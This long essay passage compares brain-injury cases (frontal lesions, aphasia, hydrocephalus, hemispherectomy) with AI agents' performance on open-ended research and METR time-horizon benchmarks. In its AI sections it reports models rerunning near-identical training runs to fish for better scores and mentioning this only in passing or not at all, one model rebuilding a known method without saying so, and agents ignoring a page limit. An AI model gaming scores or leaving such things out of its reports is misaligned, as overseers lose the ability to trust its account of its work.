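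In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), María Roca, Duncan and colleagues examined how much of the patients' impairment this objection explains. They gave a set of tests of frontal function to 44 patients with frontal damage and 35 healthy people, then adjusted for fluid intelligence. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which H.M. had passed, patients did no worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence, regardless of which part of the frontal lobe was damaged. Much of what psychologists had called executive impairment was therefore a general loss of problem-solving ability.

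Even after the correction, patients did worse on the hotel test, on explaining proverbs, and on judging whether someone in a story had said something tactless. These failures seemed to be linked to damage at the front of the right frontal lobe. Dividing time among several open-ended jobs and understanding what people mean or feel therefore apparently need more than fluid intelligence. EVR had lost both abilities. His IQ came from the kind of battery Duncan criticised, so he may have lost some fluid intelligence too, but that loss alone would not explain why the hotel test is hard for patients whose fluid intelligence matches that of healthy people.

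The correction is hard to interpret because puzzles with abstract shapes also require a person to break a problem into parts and keep track of them, which is close to what executive functions are supposed to be. When scores on the puzzles and on executive tests go together, we cannot tell from the statistics whether low fluid intelligence causes poor planning or poor planning makes people bad at the puzzles. Duncan thinks fluid intelligence and executive function are largely the same thing. If so, the card-sorting result is no surprise, and the hotel test is more informative.

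Frontal damage does not always ruin a person's life. E.L. survived an injury very like that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose skull was pierced by an iron rod in 1848. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* reports no change in E.L.'s personality and no decline in his social life or work over eight years of tests. E.L.'s damage was on one side only, while EVR's was on both. E.L. did have difficulties with decisions, but standard tests did not detect them. The researchers did not see that his brain was compensating until he had to do several things at once.

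### AI agents on research that nobody has structured for them

Most benchmarks for AI agents are like an IQ test in that someone else sets the problem and a program can check the answer. Companies also train agents on problems of this kind. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to give when code either passes its tests or fails. It is much harder when the task is to choose a new research direction and nobody will know for a year whether the choice was good.

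In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a test without this structure. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent each paper's research question, and the original researchers graded the result as conference reviewers would. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and more credit for experiments. It also had web access, but could not look up the answers because they were not online.

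The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas resembled those of the researchers. The papers they wrote were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or made-up datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. Other AI tools reviewed the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human reviewers raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

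Several of these failures resemble those of the patients. Like P.F., the agents analysed the problem competently but could not turn the analysis into good work. They stopped too early, as did the people who planned the couple's finances. The agents had hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and they could see how much remained. They also ignored explicit rules, including a limit on the paper's length, much as the patients in the shopping street broke rules they could remember.

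However, most healthy adults could not write a paper good enough for NeurIPS in six days or longer. Any adult can do Shallice and Burgess's errands, and P.F.'s work could be compared with that of a matched architect. The agents' poor research ideas could come from a lack of expertise, so they are not evidence of a frontal deficit. Failing to keep to a page limit or to use a budget is more like the patients' trouble, because these things take no expertise.

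The agents also failed differently from the patients in some ways. EVR could not stop deliberating, and the patients in the Six Element Test stayed too long on one job, whereas the agents settled too quickly. Reminders helped Manly's patients, but the agents got plenty of outside feedback and did not use it well, so an alarm like J.C.'s would probably not be enough for them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. But a weak scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and files, probably didn't cause the failures. Kirgis's team saw nearly all of them again when they repeated one of the projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the scaffold OpenAI had built for it.

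The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with a task that a program could score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

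Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for that. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

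The task is a useful middle case because it had a score but no set method for achieving it. The agents did not do well, apparently because they need both a checkable answer and a problem in which small steps bring progress, so that trying many variations helps.

### METR's time horizons

To work out a model's time horizon, METR's researchers record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks. They then have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human needs. In the original version, the chance of success at a task that takes a human time *t* is

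p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, p is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the chance of success is 80% only for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would then succeed four times in five on ten-hour tasks.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the series up to early 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information for the latest figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

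| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about one work week |

The steps between rows differ in size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the step from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easy range, while the step from o1 to GPT-5.2 lies beyond it. On this analysis, progress was more impressive in 2025 than in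 2024.

A long time horizon is also weak evidence of ability at other kinds of work. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a newly hired contractor, so an experienced employee would be faster. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

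Judging by company data, the difference is large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from converting one kind of score into another, and real projects also involve colleagues and old code that METR's tasks leave out. But a factor of 30 is hard to explain by these alone, and it fits the idea that the tests supply structure that ordinary work does not.

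METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks to METR's suite and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models continued to improve exponentially on the tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

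Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Kirgis on the study of the unpublished papers, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

It seems clear from METR's and Epoch AI's tests that there is a gap, but it is harder to say whether it is growing. Horizons in hours and grades out of six have no common unit, so even if both rise, the gap could seem to widen or shrink depending on the scale.

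### Signs that the gap is closing

Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at open-ended work too. Epoch AI had models do its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a smaller trial in February, AI had failed every task that an Epoch researcher tried to hand over. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in results is large.

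In August 2026 Prime Intellect ran a contest in which 18 models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, but Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. Although the contest had a simple score, the differences in performance came from the models' judgement in choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results.

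Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic have gone further with an open question, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they report that their agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and outperformed human researchers. But people had already reduced the question to a number that a program could compute. P.F. managed this part of the work, while Kirgis's agents did it badly when they had to choose their own datasets and standards.

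According to The Decoder, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working from a fairly vague prompt, took a smaller model, Luna, through the later stages of its training. This task is less like a benchmark than anything in METR's older suite, but it is still a familiar kind of job, one where an engineer has seen many examples of success. Models do worse when they have to decide what success means. In November, five models all fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required them to design their own experiments and measures, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

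Newer models did better on Epoch AI's training task, but they had probably seen the paper with the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Owen and Bye think it mostly relied on memory, and they note that even models that knew the method failed to match it. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year ago would have scored far lower.

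Duncan's objection suggests two possible explanations for poor open-ended work in AI. It may reflect a shortage of general ability, like the patients' poor card sorting, in which case it should improve as models improve at everything else. Or it may be a separate weakness, like the one the hotel test revealed, which would remain in a model with excellent scores. The results from Epoch AI's office work and Prime Intellect's contest seem to fit the first explanation better. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful seems to fit the second better, although a test has to be quite good before an expert finds it useful, so steady improvement below that level would not show.

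An AI system can also be very productive without this ability if people supply it. METR estimated in early November that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help. But METR's estimate is for people and AI working together, and researchers at the company still choose some of the directions. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's own figures, they make under 10% of these decisions, but those could include the ones that matter most.

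EVR had no one at work to make those decisions for him. He might have been a very good accountant for an employer who gave him one well-defined account at a time and checked on him every hour. Tests of what an AI system could do on its own, including whether it could do harm, have to leave out that kind of help.

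## People who lose language and keep reasoning

EVR could talk sensibly about a problem and still fail to deal with it. S.A., a retired police officer, has something like the opposite difficulty. An infection in middle age damaged blood vessels on the left side of his brain and destroyed much of the tissue that people use for language. He cannot speak or write a sentence, and if someone tells him "the man killed the lion", he cannot tell which of them died. Yet he solves puzzles with abstract shapes better than almost anyone else his age.

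S.A. has aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia have trouble speaking fluently but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak easily but understand badly. Global aphasia impairs both speech and understanding. People with global aphasia are often agrammatic, meaning they have lost the rules for combining words into sentences. Most agrammatic people can still manage simple sentences, so a loss as complete as S.A.'s is rare.

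Researchers test for agrammatism with sentences that make just as much sense with the two roles swapped. The patient hears or reads "the man killed the lion" and chooses between a picture of that event and a picture of a lion killing a man. Half of the sentences are in the passive, so always assuming that the first noun names the killer doesn't help. Someone who understands only the individual words will get about half the answers right.

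### Causes, beliefs and sums

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal tested whether S.A. could still reason about causes and about other people's minds. The philosopher Adams (2020) describes the tests in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*. In one, S.A. saw a picture of an event and pointed to its likely cause. For a car that had hit a tree, the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also scored at the 84th percentile on a standard part of an intelligence test, in which he arranged line drawings to tell a story.

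Before testing what he knew about other people's beliefs, the researchers prepared him with a simpler task. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while they showed a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted the balls while they showed a card with the word "really". After that, they could show him a pillbox full of buttons and ask what someone else would think was in it. He made some mistakes but did much better than chance. M.R., a man who had lost his grammar after a stroke, answered all five questions of this kind correctly and scored at the 64th percentile on the reasoning tests.

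Arithmetic is a harder test because it resembles grammar. 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same symbols, and only their order shows which number is subtracted from which, just as word order shows who killed whom. Brackets can be nested, as clauses can. Some researchers had therefore suggested that people calculate using the mental processes that handle grammar. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested S.A. and two men who had had strokes, S.O. and P.R. S.O. was a former professor with advanced training in mathematics.

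| | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences matched to pictures (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences matched to pictures (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in both orders (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men's scores on problems with brackets look less impressive, but only 7 of their 52 wrong answers came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right, which would give 24 instead of 6 for 36 ÷ (3 × 2). So they nearly always respected the structure and presumably made their other mistakes in the calculation. They could also keep writing new numbers between two whole numbers. S.O. went from 2.9 to 2.99 and 2.995, then changed the last digit instead of adding another.

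The study had no healthy comparison group, so it can't show that the men's arithmetic was as good as before. S.O., the professor, got only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right. But nobody gets 34 out of 40 right by guessing when the answer can be any number, and the same men were guessing about simple sentences.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, did include a comparison group. They tested S.A. again at 78, along with G.S., a 50-year-old with a similar loss of language. The men saw a list of numbers turn into another list, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as many as healthy people of their age. On a standard matrix test, G.S. scored 1.8 standard deviations above the average for his age and S.A. scored 2.3 above, higher than about 99% of people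 his age.

### How much language was left

Adams worries that these patients may have used words to understand what the researchers wanted from them. Varley told him that explaining the tasks had taken gestures, drawings and a lot of patience, which wouldn't have been needed if ordinary instructions had worked. But a patient who grasps a task with such help could still represent it to himself in whatever language he has left.

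Both patients still understood many single words. S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, and P.R. matched all 66 written ones. So the patients are better evidence that people can reason without grammar than that they can reason without words. S.A.'s arithmetic is an exception. He matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits less than half the time, yet scored 19 out of 20 in each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it is very unlikely that he was calculating in spoken words.

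S.A. also accounts for a surprising share of the evidence. He took part in the studies of 2000, 2005 and 2026. He and P.R. also took part in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, which found that the two men understood pictures of events as well as healthy people did. Kean's team, which includes Varley, argues that the small numbers are justified because people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with the language they have left. That is a good reason to study S.A., but his success, like J.C.'s, doesn't show how many others could do the same.

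### What brain scans add

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines the evidence from patients with brain scans of healthy people. A set of brain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, becomes active when someone reads, listens, speaks or writes, but is largely quiet when the same person does arithmetic, reads computer code or thinks about what someone else believes.

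Kean and colleagues looked for the same pattern in logic. They first located each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to strings of meaningless words. Then the volunteers judged arguments such as "If the block is large, it is blue. The block is large. So it is blue." A harder version concluded from "it is not blue" that "it is not large". The language areas responded to both versions, since people have to read both, but no more strongly to the harder one, so the extra reasoning seems to have happened elsewhere. When volunteers worked out the rules for number lists, the language areas responded less than a quarter as strongly as they did to sentences.

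A brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Healthy people's language areas respond to pictures of events, though less than to descriptions of them. Yet S.A. and P.R. could interpret the pictures with those areas largely destroyed. Scans alone would be weak evidence, but together with the patients' abilities they make it very unlikely that adults do logic or arithmetic in the language they speak.

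Fedorenko and colleagues go further and argue that language is mainly for communication. Common words tend to be short, and languages tend to put related words close together, which makes sentences easier to say and follow. Words with several meanings would be a nuisance if people thought in language, but in conversation the context usually shows which meaning is intended. Someone once designed a language without any ambiguity, and it was too complicated for people to learn. This part of the argument is less secure, because a code that works well for talking might also be useful for thinking, and Fedorenko and colleagues admit that some of these features may have other explanations.

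In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies that language creates thoughts and, like art, has no purpose. But if language creates thoughts, it is hard to see how G.S. worked out 39 rules that were new to him.

### Reasoning often suffers in aphasia

Larger studies of aphasia have linked language loss to worse performance on some reasoning tests. In 2005, Juliana Baldo and her colleagues tested 41 stroke patients on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Those with worse language did worse, especially if they had trouble understanding speech, but language ability was unrelated to how well they copied patterns with blocks. In 2010 the group gave a matrix test to 107 patients with damage to the left hemisphere. According to the review *Inner Speech*, patients with aphasia did worse than the others, particularly on puzzles that required working out relations rather than just matching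 a pattern. Poor scores on those puzzles were associated with damage to areas of the left temporal lobe typically involved in language.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared how well 37 patients with aphasia and 23 without it arranged drawings into a story. The patients with aphasia earned 35% of the points, and the others earned 61%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the amount of brain damage, which was more than four times as large in the aphasia group. They suggest that inner speech and verbal working memory help people reason.

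Losing language may not have caused the low scores. Adjusting for the size of an injury does not adjust for its location, and a stroke that damages the language areas often damages neighbouring areas used for other kinds of thinking. The patients' understanding of speech had a correlation of only 0.27 with their story scores, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. Five of the 37 patients with aphasia scored in the clearly impaired range on the story task, and seven did so on spotting what was missing from a drawing, which is supposed to need less reasoning.

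Another large study also suggests that reasoning depends on brain areas other than the language areas. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* tested 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain. Those with damage to the right frontal lobe did worst at analogies and some kinds of deduction, whereas language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people.

S.A. and M.R. are the best counterexamples to the results from Baldo's group, because they arranged drawings well despite having almost no grammar. If the task required grammar, they should have done worse than nearly everyone in Baldo's sample. But the group studies are a better guide to what usually happens. A doctor who read only about S.A. might assume that a new patient with global aphasia could still manage money, but *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and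 precise versus approximate numeracy*, a 2025 study, notes that people with global aphasia consistently have the most severe trouble with numbers.

### Learning to reason without language

S.A., M.R. and G.S. all grew up with language, so they may have needed it to learn the reasoning they later did without it. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children learn the idea of exact quantities, and that grammar may give them a template for brackets in arithmetic.

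Chelsea was born deaf and first encountered language at 32, when she got hearing aids. She learned only a limited amount. Baldo and colleagues report that she did well on several tests of spatial ability but much worse on matrices and on arranging drawings into a story. We would expect this result if people need language to learn to reason. But a child who can't talk to anyone also misses school and most of what other people could tell her, and either loss could explain her scores.

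Other deaf people who grew up with little or no language have learned mathematics and can reason about relations and causes, as Fedorenko and colleagues point out, though some of their abilities develop late. Babies and some animals also solve problems without language. The evidence suggests that some reasoning develops without language, but that language speeds up learning to reason, partly by letting people learn from each other. Nobody has shown how far a person's reasoning could develop without language, and Kean and colleagues list this among the questions they can't answer.

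Some people can also learn new symbols after losing language. In 1973, Andrea Glass and two colleagues taught seven people with global aphasia to use paper cut-outs as words, Adams reports. They started with symbols for "same" and "different", which took about a month to learn. Most then learned a symbol for "not", and they learned to understand and make strings such as "Andrea stir water" with 80% accuracy. These patients had lost English but kept some ability to think with symbols, which may be what they needed for mathematics.

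### Fluent models and weak thought

Language models seemed for a while to be S.A.'s opposite. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argued that they knew the words and grammar of a language very well but were unreliable at using language to reason and act in the world. Similarly, many people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have an intellectual disability but close to typical language, and some people with brain injuries speak normally but struggle to solve problems. A listener who judged their reasoning by their fluency would overestimate it.

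The 2023 argument no longer describes the best models. METR's time horizons have grown enormously since then, and the tasks used to measure them are mostly programming, which takes a lot of exact reasoning. Progress in mathematics was also a major reason for Patel's forecast of expert-level AI. The remaining weaknesses, such as choosing a research direction or judging when a result is good enough, look more like EVR's than like failures of logic.

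Part of the argument still holds, though, because the progress since 2025 does not show that fluency brings reasoning with it. The argument was partly about what a system can learn by predicting the next word, and companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The progress shows that a system can have both fluency and reasoning, and that extra training on text and code can supply much of what fluency did not.

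Models also seem to use language for reasoning in a way S.A. does not. GPT-5 did much worse on the imagery puzzles when McCarty and Morales cut the text it could write before answering, whereas S.A. could still do arithmetic after losing nearly all of his grammar. Models may still separate language from arithmetic to some extent. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models encode equations and ordinary sentences in separate regions of their internal activity. But word problems, which combine the two, formed a third group, and a classifier trained to tell language from arithmetic labelled them as language at every layer. If a model translated the words into a sum and then solved it, the classifier should have labelled the problems as arithmetic at some layers.

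Separate patterns of activity are weaker evidence than separate abilities, because a network might well represent two such different kinds of input differently even if it processed them the same way. A closer equivalent of S.A.'s illness would be disabling the parts of a model that handle grammar and testing whether it can still calculate.

### Abilities learned from text

S.A.'s case suggests that a system trained only on text would have to acquire reasoning as well as language, because the two are separate in people. It doesn't show that text is a poor source of reasoning. Written proofs, programs and arguments contain a lot of reasoning, and learning to predict them well might require learning some of the reasoning that produced them. People with Williams syndrome don't settle whether text can teach reasoning, because whatever limits their reasoning would presumably limit what they could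 learn from any source. A model has no such disorder and reads far more than any person could.

No human has learned everything from text. S.A. had spent decades handling objects and dealing with people before his illness, and Chelsea had done so for 32 years without language. The people who could not form mental images had also seen the world. So we can learn little from these people about what a model might lack because it has never seen or touched anything.

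An examiner who judged S.A. by conversation would conclude that he could not think, and he would fail nearly any benchmark that put its questions in sentences. Varley used digits and drawings to find out what he could do. With a fluent model, the risk is overestimating its reasoning, because a well-written answer can hide a bad argument. Testers can reduce that risk by asking for something that good prose cannot improve, such as a number or a program that has to run.

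## Hydrocephalus and other cases of missing brain tissue

S.A. lost his grammar after an infection killed part of his brain. Some people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the skull, seem to be missing far more of their brains than he was, yet have normal intelligence. Their scans appear to show a pool of fluid surrounded by a thin rim of brain. The most famous was a British mathematics student in the 1970s who had a reported IQ of 126 and, supposedly, "virtually no brain".

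The brain produces fluid in hollow spaces called ventricles, and the fluid normally drains into the blood. In hydrocephalus the fluid does not drain properly, so the ventricles swell and press the brain outwards against the skull. A baby's skull bones have not yet joined, so the head swells too. Surgeons can treat the condition with a shunt, a tube that carries the fluid away.

A stroke kills neurons within hours, but fluid that builds up slowly stretches and squeezes brain tissue, which may stay alive and can recover. Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017), in *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*, review the work of John Lorber, the paediatrician who scanned the student. Lorber followed 54 babies who had at most 10 millimetres of brain between the fluid and the skull. After treatment, 21 of them grew up with no sign of hydrocephalus. One boy had a layer of brain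 3 millimetres thick at seven weeks and an IQ of 135 at age ten.

In hydranencephaly, by contrast, the brain's two hemispheres are absent. In *Volumetric analysis of cerebrospinal fluid and brain parenchyma*, Radoš, Klarica and colleagues (2014) measured 3,375 cubic centimetres of fluid and 80 of brain in the upper part of the skull of a 30-year-old woman with the condition. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, notes that no one has reported a person with hydranencephaly who had normal abilities. One patient turned his head towards music but needed a feeding tube.

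### Lorber's mathematics student

The student became famous through "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", an article by Roger Lewin in *Science* in 1980. *Long-term memory* (Forsdyke, 2014) quotes Lorber's remarks from it. A normal brain has about 4.5 centimetres of tissue between the ventricles and the surface, but the student had "a millimeter or so". Lorber could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150, but he said it was nowhere near the normal 1.5 kilograms.

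Lorber wrote a book chapter about his patients in 1983, and Jackson and Lorber's *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (1984) appeared in a surgical journal. These publications contradict Gwern's claim that Lorber never published his data, and the blogger Neuroskeptic's claim, in *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, that he never did so in a scientific journal. Nahm and colleagues give figures from both publications that differ from the famous ones.

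| | *Science* article, 1980 | Lorber's publications, 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's IQ | 126 | 130 (verbal 140) |
| Student's brain | 50 to 150 g, against a normal 1,500 g | 56% of normal volume |
| Patients with the most fluid | 60 of about 600 | 16 of 687 |
| Share of these with an IQ of about 100 or more | half | half |

The two figures for the student's brain cannot both be right. Suppose his head was a ball with a radius of 8 centimetres, slightly larger than normal because hydrocephalus usually enlarges the head. A layer of brain one millimetre thick around the inside would have a volume of about 80 cubic centimetres, as little as the woman with hydranencephaly had. A layer one centimetre thick would have a volume of about 700 cubic centimetres, roughly half a normal brain. But fluid would still fill 77% of a scan through the middle of the ball (7² ÷ 8²), so a scan can look almost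 empty when half the brain is there. The 56% is also only an estimate, and it includes structures other than the hemispheres, although the hemispheres had probably shrunk more.

The anthropologist John Hawks, whose criticisms Gwern summarises, doubted that a 1970s scanner could measure a layer one millimetre thick. He also found it odd that a doctor would send a healthy student to a specialist because of a large head. The published account explains the referral, since the student had sought advice at 20 about a hormonal problem with his physical development. He also had occasional seizures from the age of 23. He was therefore less healthy than the popular story suggests, but his intelligence is better documented than the sceptics say, because Lorber gave his age for the result (25) and named the standard adult test.

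Hawks's best objection is that if half of the worst-affected patients had an IQ above 100, as half of healthy people do, then extreme hydrocephalus apparently had no effect on intelligence. But the group had only 16 patients, eight of them above 100, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Lorber was also looking for surprising cases, which may have made them seem more common than they are.

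### The French civil servant

The best-documented recent case is less surprising. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a French civil servant, married with two children, whose scan showed enormous ventricles. Several structures, including the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres, were not visible in their usual places, probably because the fluid had pushed them outwards. He had an IQ of 75, lower than about 95% of people. His verbal IQ was 84, and his performance IQ, measured by tasks such as arranging blocks, was 70.

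Forsdyke put the Frenchman "in the low normal range" and counted his case as one of two independent confirmations of Lorber's findings. The other was a 2012 Brazilian paper, which the journal later retracted because it seemed to describe the same man. Neither case confirms that someone with this condition can have an IQ of 126.

The civil servant contrasts with EVR, who had a far higher IQ but could not keep a job or a marriage. Gwern suggests that people with low IQs can appear fully capable while their lives are repetitive and others help them, but get into trouble when something new happens. That may be true of the civil servant, but nobody has published enough detail about his work or home life to tell.

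Other people with very large ventricles do have normal intelligence. Nahm and colleagues mention a 44-year-old woman with an IQ of 98 who worked as an administrator for a government agency and spoke seven languages. *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023* (2024) includes a study by Lucia Darie and colleagues of 30 adults with long-standing enlarged ventricles. A third had above-average verbal IQs, only two were unemployed, and ventricle size was not significantly related to IQ. But three of the seven people with the highest IQs had impaired executive functions and were slow at processing information. As with EVR, their IQ scores alone would not have revealed these problems.

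### What the scans might mean

Forsdyke, a biochemist, thinks these cases challenge the idea that the brain stores memories in its tissue. Storing more information usually takes more material. If a person with 5% of a normal brain remembers as much as anyone else, he argues, memories may exist in some unknown subatomic form or even outside the body. He still considers storage inside the brain more likely.

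Nahm and colleagues, whose work the Society for Psychical Research funded, are more cautious. They conclude that scientists poorly understand how the brain's structure relates to its abilities, which is hard to dispute. But they also ask whether "the self" might help direct the brain's repairs, citing an argument that a brain that has lost its language area would need a control centre to detect the loss and organise a replacement.

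Forsdyke's argument depends on the 5% figure, which Lorber's own measurements do not support. Practice explains how other tissue takes over a lost function more simply than a control centre that detects the loss. A child who has lost the usual language area still hears people talk and tries to make herself understood, and whatever tissue helps her do so gets the practice.

Gwern argues that if a small fraction of the brain were enough, evolution would not have kept so much of an organ that uses so much energy, and that if hydrocephalus could raise intelligence, as some people have claimed, an unusual number of leading scientists would have it. These are good reasons to reject the idea that most of the brain is unnecessary. They are weaker evidence on whether a person who lost 40% of it, slowly and early, could do well in a modern country with medical care.

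Neuroskeptic's explanation is that the grey matter, which contains the bodies of the neurons, looks largely intact in the scans that Forsdyke published. The missing tissue seems to be white matter, the fibres that connect neurons, and even that may be packed more tightly instead of lost. Checking this would require examining the tissue after death. *Ventricular Wall Granulations and Draining of Cerebrospinal Fluid in Chronic Giant Hydrocephalus* (Masdeu, Pascual and colleagues, 2009) reports an autopsy of a man with this condition, but its findings concern how the fluid drained, not how many neurons he had.

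A rat known as R222 shows how easily tests can miss a problem. Researchers found its severe hydrocephalus by chance while scanning two-year-old rats. *Life without a brain* reports that its health, appearance and weight were the same as the other rats', and that its movement and spatial memory were normal. But a laboratory rat has plenty of food and no predators, as the researchers pointed out, so some deficits might not show.

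### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Researchers have tested many of these patients, and unlike in the hydrocephalus cases, there is no doubt about what is missing. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up patients of Johns Hopkins Hospital about five years after surgery on average. Some had Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation of one hemisphere that usually starts in childhood. Others had been born with malformed cortex or damaged blood vessels.

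| Cause of the seizures | Patients | Average age at surgery | Average IQ (standard deviation) | In mainstream school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome | 37 | 9.2 | 72.8 (20.1) | 26 |
| Malformed cortex | 27 | 4.6 | 37.0 (19.6) | 6 |
| Blood vessels | 7 | 6.8 | 78.3 (15.4) | 5 |

The group with the youngest average age at surgery did worst, although young brains usually recover better. The cause of the epilepsy was the best predictor of later ability, perhaps because malformations often affect more than the hemisphere that surgeons remove. IQ also varies widely within each group. With an average of 72.8 and a standard deviation of 20, about one patient in eleven would have an IQ of 100 or more.

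Most of the damage came before the operation. Of the 53 patients tested both before and after surgery, 34 changed by less than 15 IQ points, 11 lost 15 or more and 8 gained 15 or more. Removing half the brain therefore had little effect on most patients' IQ, but that half was already diseased and was disrupting the other, so these results don't show what a person could do with half of a healthy brain.

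The remaining hemisphere takes over some functions better than others. Rasmussen patients who had lost the left hemisphere scored 66 on a vocabulary test, against 89 for those who had lost the right. Nearly all hemispherectomy patients have some weakness on the side of the body opposite the removed hemisphere. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports a later series of operations in which 26% of patients had severe cognitive impairment, while two had finished university and could drive.

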